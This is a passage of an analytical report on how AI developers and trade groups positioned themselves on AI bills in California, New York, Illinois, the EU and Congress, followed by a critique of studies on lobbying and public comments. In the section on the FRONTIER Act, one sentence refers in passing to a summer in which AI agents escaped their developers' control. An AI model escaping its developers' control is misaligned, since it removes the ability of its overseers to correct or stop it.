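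Google took no public position of its own on SB 53, but TechNet, a trade group that represents it, opposed the bill as too broad and said that its disclosure rules could expose trade secrets. The Future of Life Institute similarly reports that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. As of November 2025, the institute's table listed no position on the RAISE Act for OpenAI or Anthropic, although Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, had criticised the bill.

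Illinois shows why we can't reliably infer a company's position on one bill from its support for another. OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic backed SB 3261, but a different bill, SB 315, became law. SB 315 has the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic resisted in 2024 and a yearly audit that neither company's preferred bill was known for.

### Europe

In 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, the large developers wanted the rules to apply to uses of AI. OpenAI lobbied officials to spare general models such as GPT-4 from strict duties unless someone adapted them for a particular purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind argued that regulation should target downstream applications. Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. Laufer and colleagues' model predicts a similar position for a developer that sells to many small customers, but a company that sincerely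 believed harm depends on use would also take it.

The final Act put duties on general-purpose models anyway. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, which developers can follow to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

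Signing the code doesn't necessarily show support for the Act, which binds developers whether or not they sign. A company that disliked the law might still sign to get a clearer way of complying with it. Refusing is more informative, because a developer that refuses gives up that convenience. Meta refused, and part of the reason may be that it had released its leading models with open weights, since duties to manage a model's risks are harder to carry out once anyone can download it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral also publishes weights and it signed.

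### Rules on uses

xAI went further against Colorado's 2024 AI Act than any developer went against SB 1047, by suing over it, so its code on that act is "oppose". The lawsuit doesn't reveal whether xAI liked the replacement that Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026.

The trade association CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026, Broadband Breakfast reports. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of a fragmented regulatory environment, but he signed it.

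The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses to 2027 and 2028. When OpenAI and Google asked for rules on uses in 2023, the alternative was duties on their models, and they were arguing about where duties should fall. It would be a mistake to count their request as support for the high-risk duties.

Developers seem to have put more of their own effort into frontier rules than into rules on applications such as hiring or lending. At least five of them wrote letters or made statements about SB 1047, and Anthropic's first letter went through the bill almost clause by clause. This fits the idea that developers care most about duties that bind them directly and leave application rules to the firms that use their models. The comparison is shaky, though, because the Future of Life Institute's table covers three state frontier bills and no state application rules, so it would not show developers'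 positions on application rules even if they had taken them.

Companies can also ask Congress to block all application rules, which is easier than opposing them one at a time.

### The fight over state laws

In 2025 a federal budget bill contained a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI, which would have stopped both frontier rules and most application rules. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* reports that OpenAI lobbied publicly for such a moratorium, citing SB 1047. Most companies left the lobbying to associations such as the Chamber of Commerce, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. But Microsoft's head of US government affairs, Fred Humphries, warned of 50 states with "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". He clearly favoured preemption, but it is less clear whether Microsoft wanted ten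 years of it with no federal rules in the meantime.

Anthropic opposed the ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that states should keep the authority to set transparency and safety standards.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the ban on state AI rules by 99 votes to 1. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), Hung calls this a clear rejection but attributes the episode to persistent pressure to centralise authority. That pressure has continued. By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund.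 The tech industry welcomed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Later proposals were narrower.

| Proposal | State AI laws it would override |
|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most of them, for ten years |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Rules on how developers build models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in disclosure, audits and incident reports |
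| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Rules in the same three areas, plus state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

The industry argues that preemption would make AI rules consistent. At a debate in December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of states that require age verification while restricting the personal data a company would need for it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his view that inconsistent rules hurt smaller businesses most. The problem he described is real, and some legislators with no obvious stake agree. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork". CCIA's figures are less trustworthy.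 Its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption.

Schruers also said that the objective was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". A ten-year ban on state rules, with no federal rules to replace them, would have produced little consistency beyond a shared absence of regulation, so a company that wanted only consistency should have had little enthusiasm for it.

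Anthropic's public statements on preemption have been consistent over two years, though the Future of Life Institute thinks the company changed its mind. The Institute points to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which said that the federal level was the best place to address frontier safety. Anthropic had told Newsom nearly the same thing in August 2024, when it said that these risks might in theory be best handled federally but that it doubted Congress would act in time. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026, a week after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the company told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. Anthropic's position therefore depends heavily on what counts as "rigorous".

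### The FRONTIER Act

*What They're Saying*, a July 2026 collection of praise for the bill by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes nine organisations, but no developers and not CCIA. Their absence doesn't show that they opposed the bill. Most of those quoted were safety groups and policy researchers. Several credited the sponsors with listening to feedback and improving on the June draft, and one welcomed the bill's narrower preemption.

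In September, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that he had met one of the bill's sponsors about mandatory independent verification and made clear that "we can support" it. Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting, says this was the first time OpenAI had backed a specific federal mandate for outside evaluators. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* also describes support for that measure. Neither article reports an endorsement of the whole bill, so OpenAI's position is coded as "support" for the audit clause and "unknown" for the rest, including preemption.

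Two years earlier OpenAI had used outside evaluations as an argument against SB 1047. It might have objected mainly to a state requiring them. It might also have changed its view of the danger after a summer in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. The mandate had also become cheaper for OpenAI, because its chief executive had just promised to bring in outside evaluators voluntarily, following a similar promise from Anthropic's. A law would therefore add less to OpenAI's costs than to those of a rival that had promised nothing. Any of these three explanations would account for the September statement. If OpenAI endorsed a strict state audit law, that would be evidence against the first.

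The positions of Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI on the bill remain unknown. Diario Libre's headline lists Google DeepMind as also supporting compulsory audits, but the article reports only that the three companies were working on an oversight body. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said the large developers supported disclosure and third-party auditing, though he didn't name any.

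In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the bill would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, much as the FRONTIER Act would. But it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge, who would have to consider the harm to the developer. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them.

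The bill infuriated safety advocates. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that it would probably make restricting a dangerous model harder than it is under existing law. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic seemed to worry more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

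Anthropic had some reason to fear the Trump administration, which had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* recounts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but pointed out that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. He said the draft had better provisions on evaluators' access to information. It would also let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, which even Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

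Distrust of the president explains why Anthropic would want a judge involved, but not why a state court should be unable to suspend a model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In the longer statement in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He also said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI safety law that didn't constrain regulation. That would make the clause a bargaining concession, though an odd one to make in an opening draft.

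The ban on federal standards is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's past statements. In August 2024 it wrote that detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices had matured. Its draft came a little over two years later and gave the Commerce Department no way to write such rules. Anthropic may think the science has matured more slowly than it hoped, or it may not trust this administration to write them.

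The policy framework behind Anthropic's draft covers developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A new laboratory that spent $1.5 billion a year on AI research but had no revenue yet would escape California's heavier duties and both tiers of the FRONTIER Act, but not Anthropic's rules. An incumbent trying to burden well-funded newcomers would want that, and so would a developer that wanted everyone building such models to slow down.

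In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan released her outline with floor preemption. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues. The election improved the prospects of AI bills, roughly as the 1964 landslide did for Medicare. A developer that becomes friendlier to strict federal rules in 2027 may only be adjusting to the new majority. OpenAI's statement in September and Anthropic's draft in October are better evidence of the companies' own views because they came before the vote, but they are still imperfect evidence because both companies could already see which way politics was moving.

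### The codes side by side

In the table, a dash means the position is unknown, not that the company was silent. For the EU code, the entries show which companies signed.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | xAI | Trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Oppose | Support if amended, then neutral | Oppose | – | Oppose | Support (Musk) | Oppose |
| SB 53 | Leaning oppose | Support | Silent | – | Silent until passage | Silent | Oppose |
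| RAISE Act, to November 2025 | Silent | Critical remarks, no formal position | Silent | – | Silent | Silent | Oppose |
| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed one chapter | – |
| Colorado's 2024 act | – | – | – | – | – | Oppose (sued) | – |
| Connecticut SB 5 | – | – | – | – | – | – | Oppose |
| Federal preemption, 2025 | Support | Oppose without a strong federal law | Support | Leaning support | Support | Silent | Support |
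| FRONTIER Act | Support for the audit clause | Offered its own bill | – | – | – | – | No endorsement |

The crude forecast correctly predicts every known trade-group position on a state bill. Among developers, it fails to predict Musk's position on SB 1047, Anthropic's on SB 53 and OpenAI's on audits. A theory based on business models does somewhat better, because it can explain why Meta resisted duties on models in Europe and why three large developers fought a bill that included liability. But it doesn't easily explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI tried to steer California toward a different approach. Both sell closed models, both had already published safety frameworks, and the law would have cost either of them little. The difference must come from something besides the type of company, such as what their leaders believe, what their staff expect, or how much effort each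 had put into a federal solution.

xAI's positions have a pattern of their own. Musk supported a bill about catastrophic risk, xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European code, and it sued over a law about discrimination. That looks like a company that accepts rules on catastrophes and resists the rest. It is also how a developer trailing the leaders might behave if it thought strict safety rules would slow them down more. Neither reading explains why xAI said nothing about SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

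### Positions nobody announced

A company chooses which bills to discuss in public, and it can say other things in private. Astral Codex Ten's sources believed that wealthy investors close to Newsom did more to kill SB 1047 than the companies that wrote letters. The sources were on the losing side and had no documents to prove this, so it is only a suspicion worth checking. Developers also did most of their early lobbying on the EU's AI Act in conversations with officials.

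Anthropic gave its draft bill to a small number of congressional offices, and outsiders saw it only because somebody leaked a copy to Politico. Without the leak, anyone classifying Anthropic's position on preemption in October 2026 would have used its public statement from June, that without a strong federal law "states should retain full authority to legislate". They would have recorded the company as opposed to preemption while it was giving legislators a draft that would override three states' frontier laws.

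## Studies that code submissions, interviews and news reports

Classifying positions by hand, as in the table above, works for a few companies and bills but would take far too long for thousands of documents. It also misses what companies say in private. Researchers have tried to address these limits by analysing public comments in bulk, interviewing policy experts and searching news reports for signs of influence.

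All of these studies rely on coding, in which a person or a language model gives each text or passage a label from a list with written definitions. Good coding is consistent, so that two coders would choose the same label, and each label also has to measure what its name suggests. Coders who mark every letter mentioning China as "national security" will be consistent but may learn very little about what the writers want.

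### What companies told the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked for views on its planned AI Action Plan and received 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, labelled all of them with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and read 45 closely. The model sorted respondents into "Big Tech", "Small Tech" and "Civil Society", and gave each response up to two of six worldviews, such as "accelerationist" (for speed and against regulation), "safety advocate" and "national security hawk".

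In an initial test, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 99% of the institution types and 85% of the worldviews. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but some that both models agreed on could still be wrong, because two models can make the same mistake.

The instructions to the model are a bigger problem. It had to label a comment "national security hawk" if the comment emphasised American AI leadership in the context of international competition. The request for comments came from an administration that had just ordered the removal of barriers to American leadership in AI, so almost anyone hoping to persuade it had a reason to write that way. The label may mostly reflect how companies tailored their comments to the administration. The model also discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or vague, including one that called AI a "huckster scam", so the results probably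 undercount people who simply oppose AI.

The groups are too broad for comparing frontier developers with their critics. "Civil Society" contains 9,318 of the 9,583 remaining responses and includes PepsiCo, JPMorgan Chase and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as well as individuals and civil rights groups. "Big Tech" includes Uber and Lockheed Martin. The close reading is more useful because Carvão and colleagues quote what each company asked for.

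| Company | Requests about rules | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal preemption of state laws | Room for both open and closed models |
| Google | Preemption of state laws affecting frontier models; rules in proportion to the risk of each use | Transparency without disclosing trade secrets |
| Meta | Preemption; no export controls on open model weights | Government use of open models |
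| Anthropic | Compulsory tests if there is evidence of critical national security risks; export controls on chips and some model weights | Keeping the government's AI Safety Institute |
| Microsoft | Voluntary, risk-based frameworks | Funding for the federal standards institute, NIST; more AI in defence and intelligence |
| Amazon | Risk-based practices developed with federal agencies | More electricity for data centres; classified computing infrastructure |

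Many of these requests match the companies' commercial interests. Meta releases open weights and opposed controls on them, while Amazon rents out computing power and wanted more electricity. Anthropic's request to restrict exports of some model weights would burden open-weight competitors, but a company worried about misuse would ask for the same thing. Its support for compulsory testing is harder to explain as an attempt to avoid costs, although such a rule adds fewer costs for a developer that already runs the tests.

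Companies with different worldview labels can still agree on policy. Carvão and colleagues call OpenAI an accelerationist and IBM a "responsible AI advocate", but IBM wanted voluntary impact assessments instead of compulsory outside audits, so the two companies were closer on what the law should require than their labels suggest.

The earlier predictions fit venture investors less well. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI, and objected to "complex compliance regimes based on the math that an engineer uses". An investor in young companies should have little to fear from frontier rules with a high threshold, unless it doubts that the threshold will stay high or depends on models the rules would cover. Another firm, True Ventures, opposed both impact assessments and liability for harm done with a developer's model. It gave no sign of fearing fixed costs more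 than lawsuits, although the economics of compliance suggests that start-ups might.

The clearest split between industry and civil society was over state laws. Google, Meta and the venture investors wanted Congress to override them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that state legislatures had begun to address fairness. Civil rights groups wanted legally enforceable bias audits and a way for people harmed by AI to obtain redress, whereas companies rarely mentioned discrimination. Hundreds of other responses were hostile to AI in general, often describing training it on copyrighted work as theft.

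Carvão and colleagues go too far in calling the responses a representative snapshot of American opinion, since people chose whether to write. They also say that large companies want preemption for scale and certainty, and that venture investors want it to help start-ups enter the market. Both explanations are plausible, but a written request for preemption isn't enough to confirm either.

The letters are most useful as a record of what companies wanted before later events changed the politics. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the federal government about "layers of laws and bureaucracy". Eighteen months later, it supported compulsory federal audits. Its earlier complaint covered more than state laws, which slightly weakens the idea that OpenAI objected to outside evaluations in California only because a state would require them.

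### Who supports their claims with sources

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warns of "information capture", in which well-funded participants gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material. Tran and colleagues checked whether AI companies' comments cite more evidence than anyone else's, as we might expect if the companies were doing this.

The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for AI terms and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. A docket is an agency's file on a proposed rule or a request for information, including the public's comments. The main statistical model of evidence types, however, lists only 26 dockets. The researchers collected 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed duplicates from letter-writing campaigns and files without usable text,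 which left 2,664 comments.

The researchers converted these comments to plain text and gave Gemini 2.5 Flash instructions with a few worked examples. They wrote separate instructions for comments that cite sources through links, footnotes or reference lists. The model copied out each sentence that contained a citation, along with the cited source. The researchers then used other software and manual checks to sort the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites.

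To measure the model's accuracy, people marked 4,813 citing sentences, links and references in 101 documents. About 82% of the citing sentences the model returned were correct, and it found about 90% of those that people had marked. For links, footnotes and references, both rates were between 80% and 82%. The researchers counted near matches as correct to avoid penalising stray punctuation.

Even an error rate of up to one in five distorts the comparison only if the model makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. To create the whole gap between businesses and universities, it would have to miss more than half of the businesses' citations while finding all of the universities', which seems unlikely.

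The table shows the results after adjusting for length. The last column gives the number of citations that Tran and colleagues' model implies for a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Citations in a typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
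| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles about eight times as often, and trade groups cited legal sources more than three times as often. Companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their trade groups. If so, counting only the companies' own comments would understate how much evidence the industry supplies.

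Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own material more than other groups. About half of the business comments did so at least once, but this share was not reliably different from that of other groups. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, of whom 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but the paper's figures contradict this. Businesses' own work made up 16% of the research they cited, while the figure for universities was 40%.

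The researchers find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture, because businesses supplied neither more technical evidence nor more academic research. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but Wagner is concerned about the volume of information, and adjusting for length removes differences in volume. A company that sends 40 pages with 30 citations cites less per page than a university that sends 5 pages with 10, but gives officials much more to read.

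A citation count also misses technical claims that have no source. If a developer described the results of its own unpublished safety tests, which nobody outside the company can check, the study would record no evidence. Developers' information advantage might be greatest for claims like these. The "business" category also covers every kind of company, so the results don't show whether frontier developers behave differently from, say, hospitals or banks.

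Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the choices open to policymakers, because these groups cite many kinds of evidence. But citing varied evidence doesn't show that a group widens those choices, since an advocacy group can cite court cases, government reports and academic papers that all support one policy. The researchers also didn't record which policy each comment recommended.

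The comments that Tran and colleagues studied probably overlap with those that Carvão and colleagues studied, since both teams downloaded material from the federal office that published the White House responses. But Carvão and colleagues kept thousands of short letters from individuals, whereas Tran and colleagues removed most such letters. Neither choice is wrong, but anyone who reports what "the public" told the government about AI should say whether they included these letters.

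### Influence outside the public record

Comments are relatively easy to study because the government publishes most of them. To learn about less visible forms of influence, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February of that year for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They showed interviewees a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

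In 15 of the 17 interviews, interviewees named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Companies could do this by warning that regulation would help China win an AI race, or by publishing voluntary safety policies that become the starting point for a law. They could also keep the discussion on technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

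Advocacy came up in 13 interviews and included private meetings, dinners and briefings. One interviewee said that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Two others independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He later joined Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

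Academic capture, in which companies influence research through funding, jobs and access to computing power, came up in ten interviews. This can happen without anyone being dishonest because, as the former staffer pointed out, a company can support people who already agree with it instead of paying others to change their minds.

Nine interviews covered what Wei and colleagues call information management, which usually means withholding information. One example was OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Only one interviewee mentioned companies overloading officials with information. That fits Tran and colleagues' finding that businesses cite relatively little, and suggests that officials should worry more about what developers leave out than how much they send.

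These counts show how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Agenda-setting may have scored highest because the term could cover almost anything a company says about AI. Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees partly through people they knew and interviewed nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. A developer's lobbyist might have described the same dinners as a way for officials to learn how the technology works.

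### How the choice of articles changes the results

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of influence in 100 news articles. They listed 27 "mechanisms of capture", including lobbying, bribery, exaggerating what AI can do and disregarding existing laws, and found 249 instances of them. Most of the common mechanisms involved public messaging or evading the law.

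The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection of 100 about regulation and capture that experts had shared in a private discussion forum. To reduce the risk of finding only what they expected, they took the other 75 from Reuters. They searched Google News for Reuters articles published around three AI summits and the EU's negotiations over the AI Act, kept those with at least one of 17 terms in the title, removed irrelevant ones, and took a sample of the rest.

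| | Forum articles (25) | Reuters articles (75) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Articles mentioning lobbying | 40% | 3% | 12% |
| Articles mentioning officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% | 10% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0% | 15% | 11% |

The figures for all 100 articles depend heavily on the mix of forum and Reuters articles. If the researchers had used 75 forum articles and 25 from Reuters, lobbying would have appeared in about 31% of the total instead of 12%. Neither figure is an estimate of how much lobbying takes place. The share in the experts' articles is probably too high because they were collecting articles about capture, while the Reuters share is probably too low because reporters seldom see private meetings and a short news story may not mention them.

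The search terms affected the results too. One term was "antitrust", and the researchers counted alleged antitrust violations as a mechanism of capture, so the search made evasion of the law look more common. The terms also included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft but not Anthropic, so an article about Anthropic could enter the Reuters sample only if its title contained another term.

Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and at least one in common for another 44, but had none in common for the other 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped labels when either thought the evidence was insufficient. This probably removed many simple mistakes, but with so little initial agreement, another team could easily have reached quite different totals.

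A more basic problem is that the researchers count conduct that may not affect regulation. Breaking copyright law to train a model may be wrong, for example, but it doesn't affect regulation unless officials change a rule or fail to enforce one as a result. Few of the 249 instances would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture without much more evidence. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much capture occurs, but they still write of its "extent and breadth" and urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which their counts alone can't justify.

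### Weaker rules or fewer competitors

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that companies would get weaker rules, not rules that hurt their competitors. They expected regulatory capture to lead to weak requirements, exemptions for particular companies, duties that fall on deployers instead of developers, or no regulation at all.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers weren't yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. That was reasonable in early 2024 but no longer applies to developers with billions of dollars in revenue. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, which is still a good argument about start-ups but not about open-weight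 developers.

The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that competitors have to spend money to catch up, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. A policy analyst thought some companies could sincerely want to protect public health and safety.

The news articles and White House submissions also suggest that the typical AI company wanted fewer or weaker rules from 2023 to 2025, though a few leading developers may have differed. Birhane and colleagues found that 16% of their articles included the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and 15% included complaints about red tape. Carvão and colleagues found that most companies wanted light regulation, with Anthropic as the main exception on safety.

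This agreement is weaker evidence because the studies aren't fully independent. Birhane and colleagues based their list of mechanisms partly on earlier research, including Wei and colleagues' interviews. The interviews, submissions and Reuters articles all date from before April 2025, so they can't show why leading developers began calling for stricter frontier rules in 2026.

Most of the interviewees also did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. When Wei and colleagues asked what regulation should achieve, the interviewees between them named 14 different goals, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation. Without some agreement on how to rank those goals, it is difficult to show that a particular rule departs from the public interest.

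### Why the effect on final rules remains unknown

None of these researchers measured whether companies changed a final rule. Carvão and colleagues published their paper in June 2025, before the White House released its plan. Tran and colleagues couldn't test for influence because many of their dockets hadn't led to a regulation. Wei and colleagues conducted their interviews before the United States was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues say their results don't address effects on regulation.

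Even with a final rule to examine, influence is hard to measure, because nobody can observe directly what the agency would have done without a developer's letter. Suppose a developer asks for ten changes to a draft and the agency makes six. If the agency would have made five of those anyway, because its staff had noticed the same faults or other commenters had complained about them, the letter caused only one change, even though the developer got 60% of what it asked for.

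Researchers who study other kinds of regulation have tried to address this problem by comparing many comments with many final rules. Tran and colleagues' review of that work describes conflicting results. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later studies, by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, found that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, did have disproportionate influence. Recent studies that use software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules find at best a weak association between what commenters ask for and what agencies adopt.

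The earlier comparison of Anthropic's 2024 requests with the amended text of SB 1047 also cannot show which changes legislators would have made without those requests.

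## Money: lobbying and election spending

A company doesn't have to tell the public when it gives legislators a confidential draft bill, but it does have to report much of what it spends on federal lobbying. Election donations are also partly recorded. These records show how much was spent much more clearly than what the spending was meant to achieve.

### What companies must disclose

Every three months, a company that employs federal lobbyists has to report an estimate of its lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives also requires it to list the issues and bills it lobbied on, its lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. The estimate includes fees for outside lobbying firms and the part of any trade-association dues that pays for lobbying. But the company reports only a single total, so outsiders can't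 tell how much it spent on a particular bill.

Companies also don't have to report which side they took. In the second quarter of 2025, Anthropic disclosed lobbying on the AI provisions of the federal budget bill, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). The bill contained a proposed ban on state AI rules, which OpenAI and Google supported and Anthropic opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Adding up AI companies' lobbying on the bill would therefore combine the ban's supporters with its opponents.

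Some companies disclose more than others. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names more than a dozen bills, mostly followed by a phrase like "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed them. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 covers $890,000 of spending and lists only broad topics, such as cybersecurity and copyright. Under House guidance, a company should give the number of any bill it lobbied on and enough detail for the public to identify the specific issue. So either OpenAI lobbied on no particular bill that quarter, or it disclosed less than it should have under the guidance.

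The biggest gap in federal lobbying reports is state lobbying. A company can calculate its total using the lobbying law's definitions, which exclude most lobbying of state officials and most advertising that urges citizens to contact their representatives. It can instead use the tax code's definitions, which include both, and it may not subtract them. OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's definitions. Their federal reports therefore omit nearly everything they spent on SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bills, even though states have passed all the American frontier AI laws so far.

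### What developers spend on federal lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic spent little in Washington until recently, but both have quickly increased their spending. The table's 2025 figures come from Axios. Its figures for the first half of 2026 come from the Financial Times, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), and its third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

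| Company | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.27 million | $3.53 million | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $1.18 million | $2.22 million | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

Both companies reported record lobbying spending in the third quarter, as did Nvidia, at $2.15 million. Nvidia uses the tax-code method, so its figure may include state lobbying that the other two leave out.

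The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' combined spending for the quarter at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the different accounting methods. This explanation is unconvincing because the methods change what each figure covers, but not what the three figures add up to. The group may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which would count those fees twice.

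The larger technology companies still spend more. Two counts for the second quarter of 2026 agree on the ranking but differ on some of the amounts: Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), from the campaign-finance reform group Issue One.

| Company | Axios | Issue One |
|---|---|---|
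| Meta | $5.99 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Google | $3.57 million | $5.3 million (Alphabet, its parent) |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | – | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

Subsidiaries can file their own reports, which may explain why Alphabet's figure is so much higher than Google's. The gap in lobbyists is wider than the gap in spending. Issue One counted 111 lobbyists working for Alphabet and 86 for Meta, out of 324 for the six companies.

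These totals include lobbying on other issues, so they don't measure how much each company cares about AI rules. Meta also lobbied on children's safety online, privacy and energy. Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter, more than OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia, on issues including tariffs and age checks in app stores, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

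A company's lobbying can rise for several reasons, even if it sells little besides AI. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying report lists Pentagon procurement and "supply chain risk" among its issues. Because of its disputes with the Trump administration, the company would have needed more lobbyists that year even if it had no opinion on rules for frontier AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the industry's lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about seeking government support. That may be true of the industry, but the disclosure forms can't confirm it for any one developer.

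### Leading the Future and Public First

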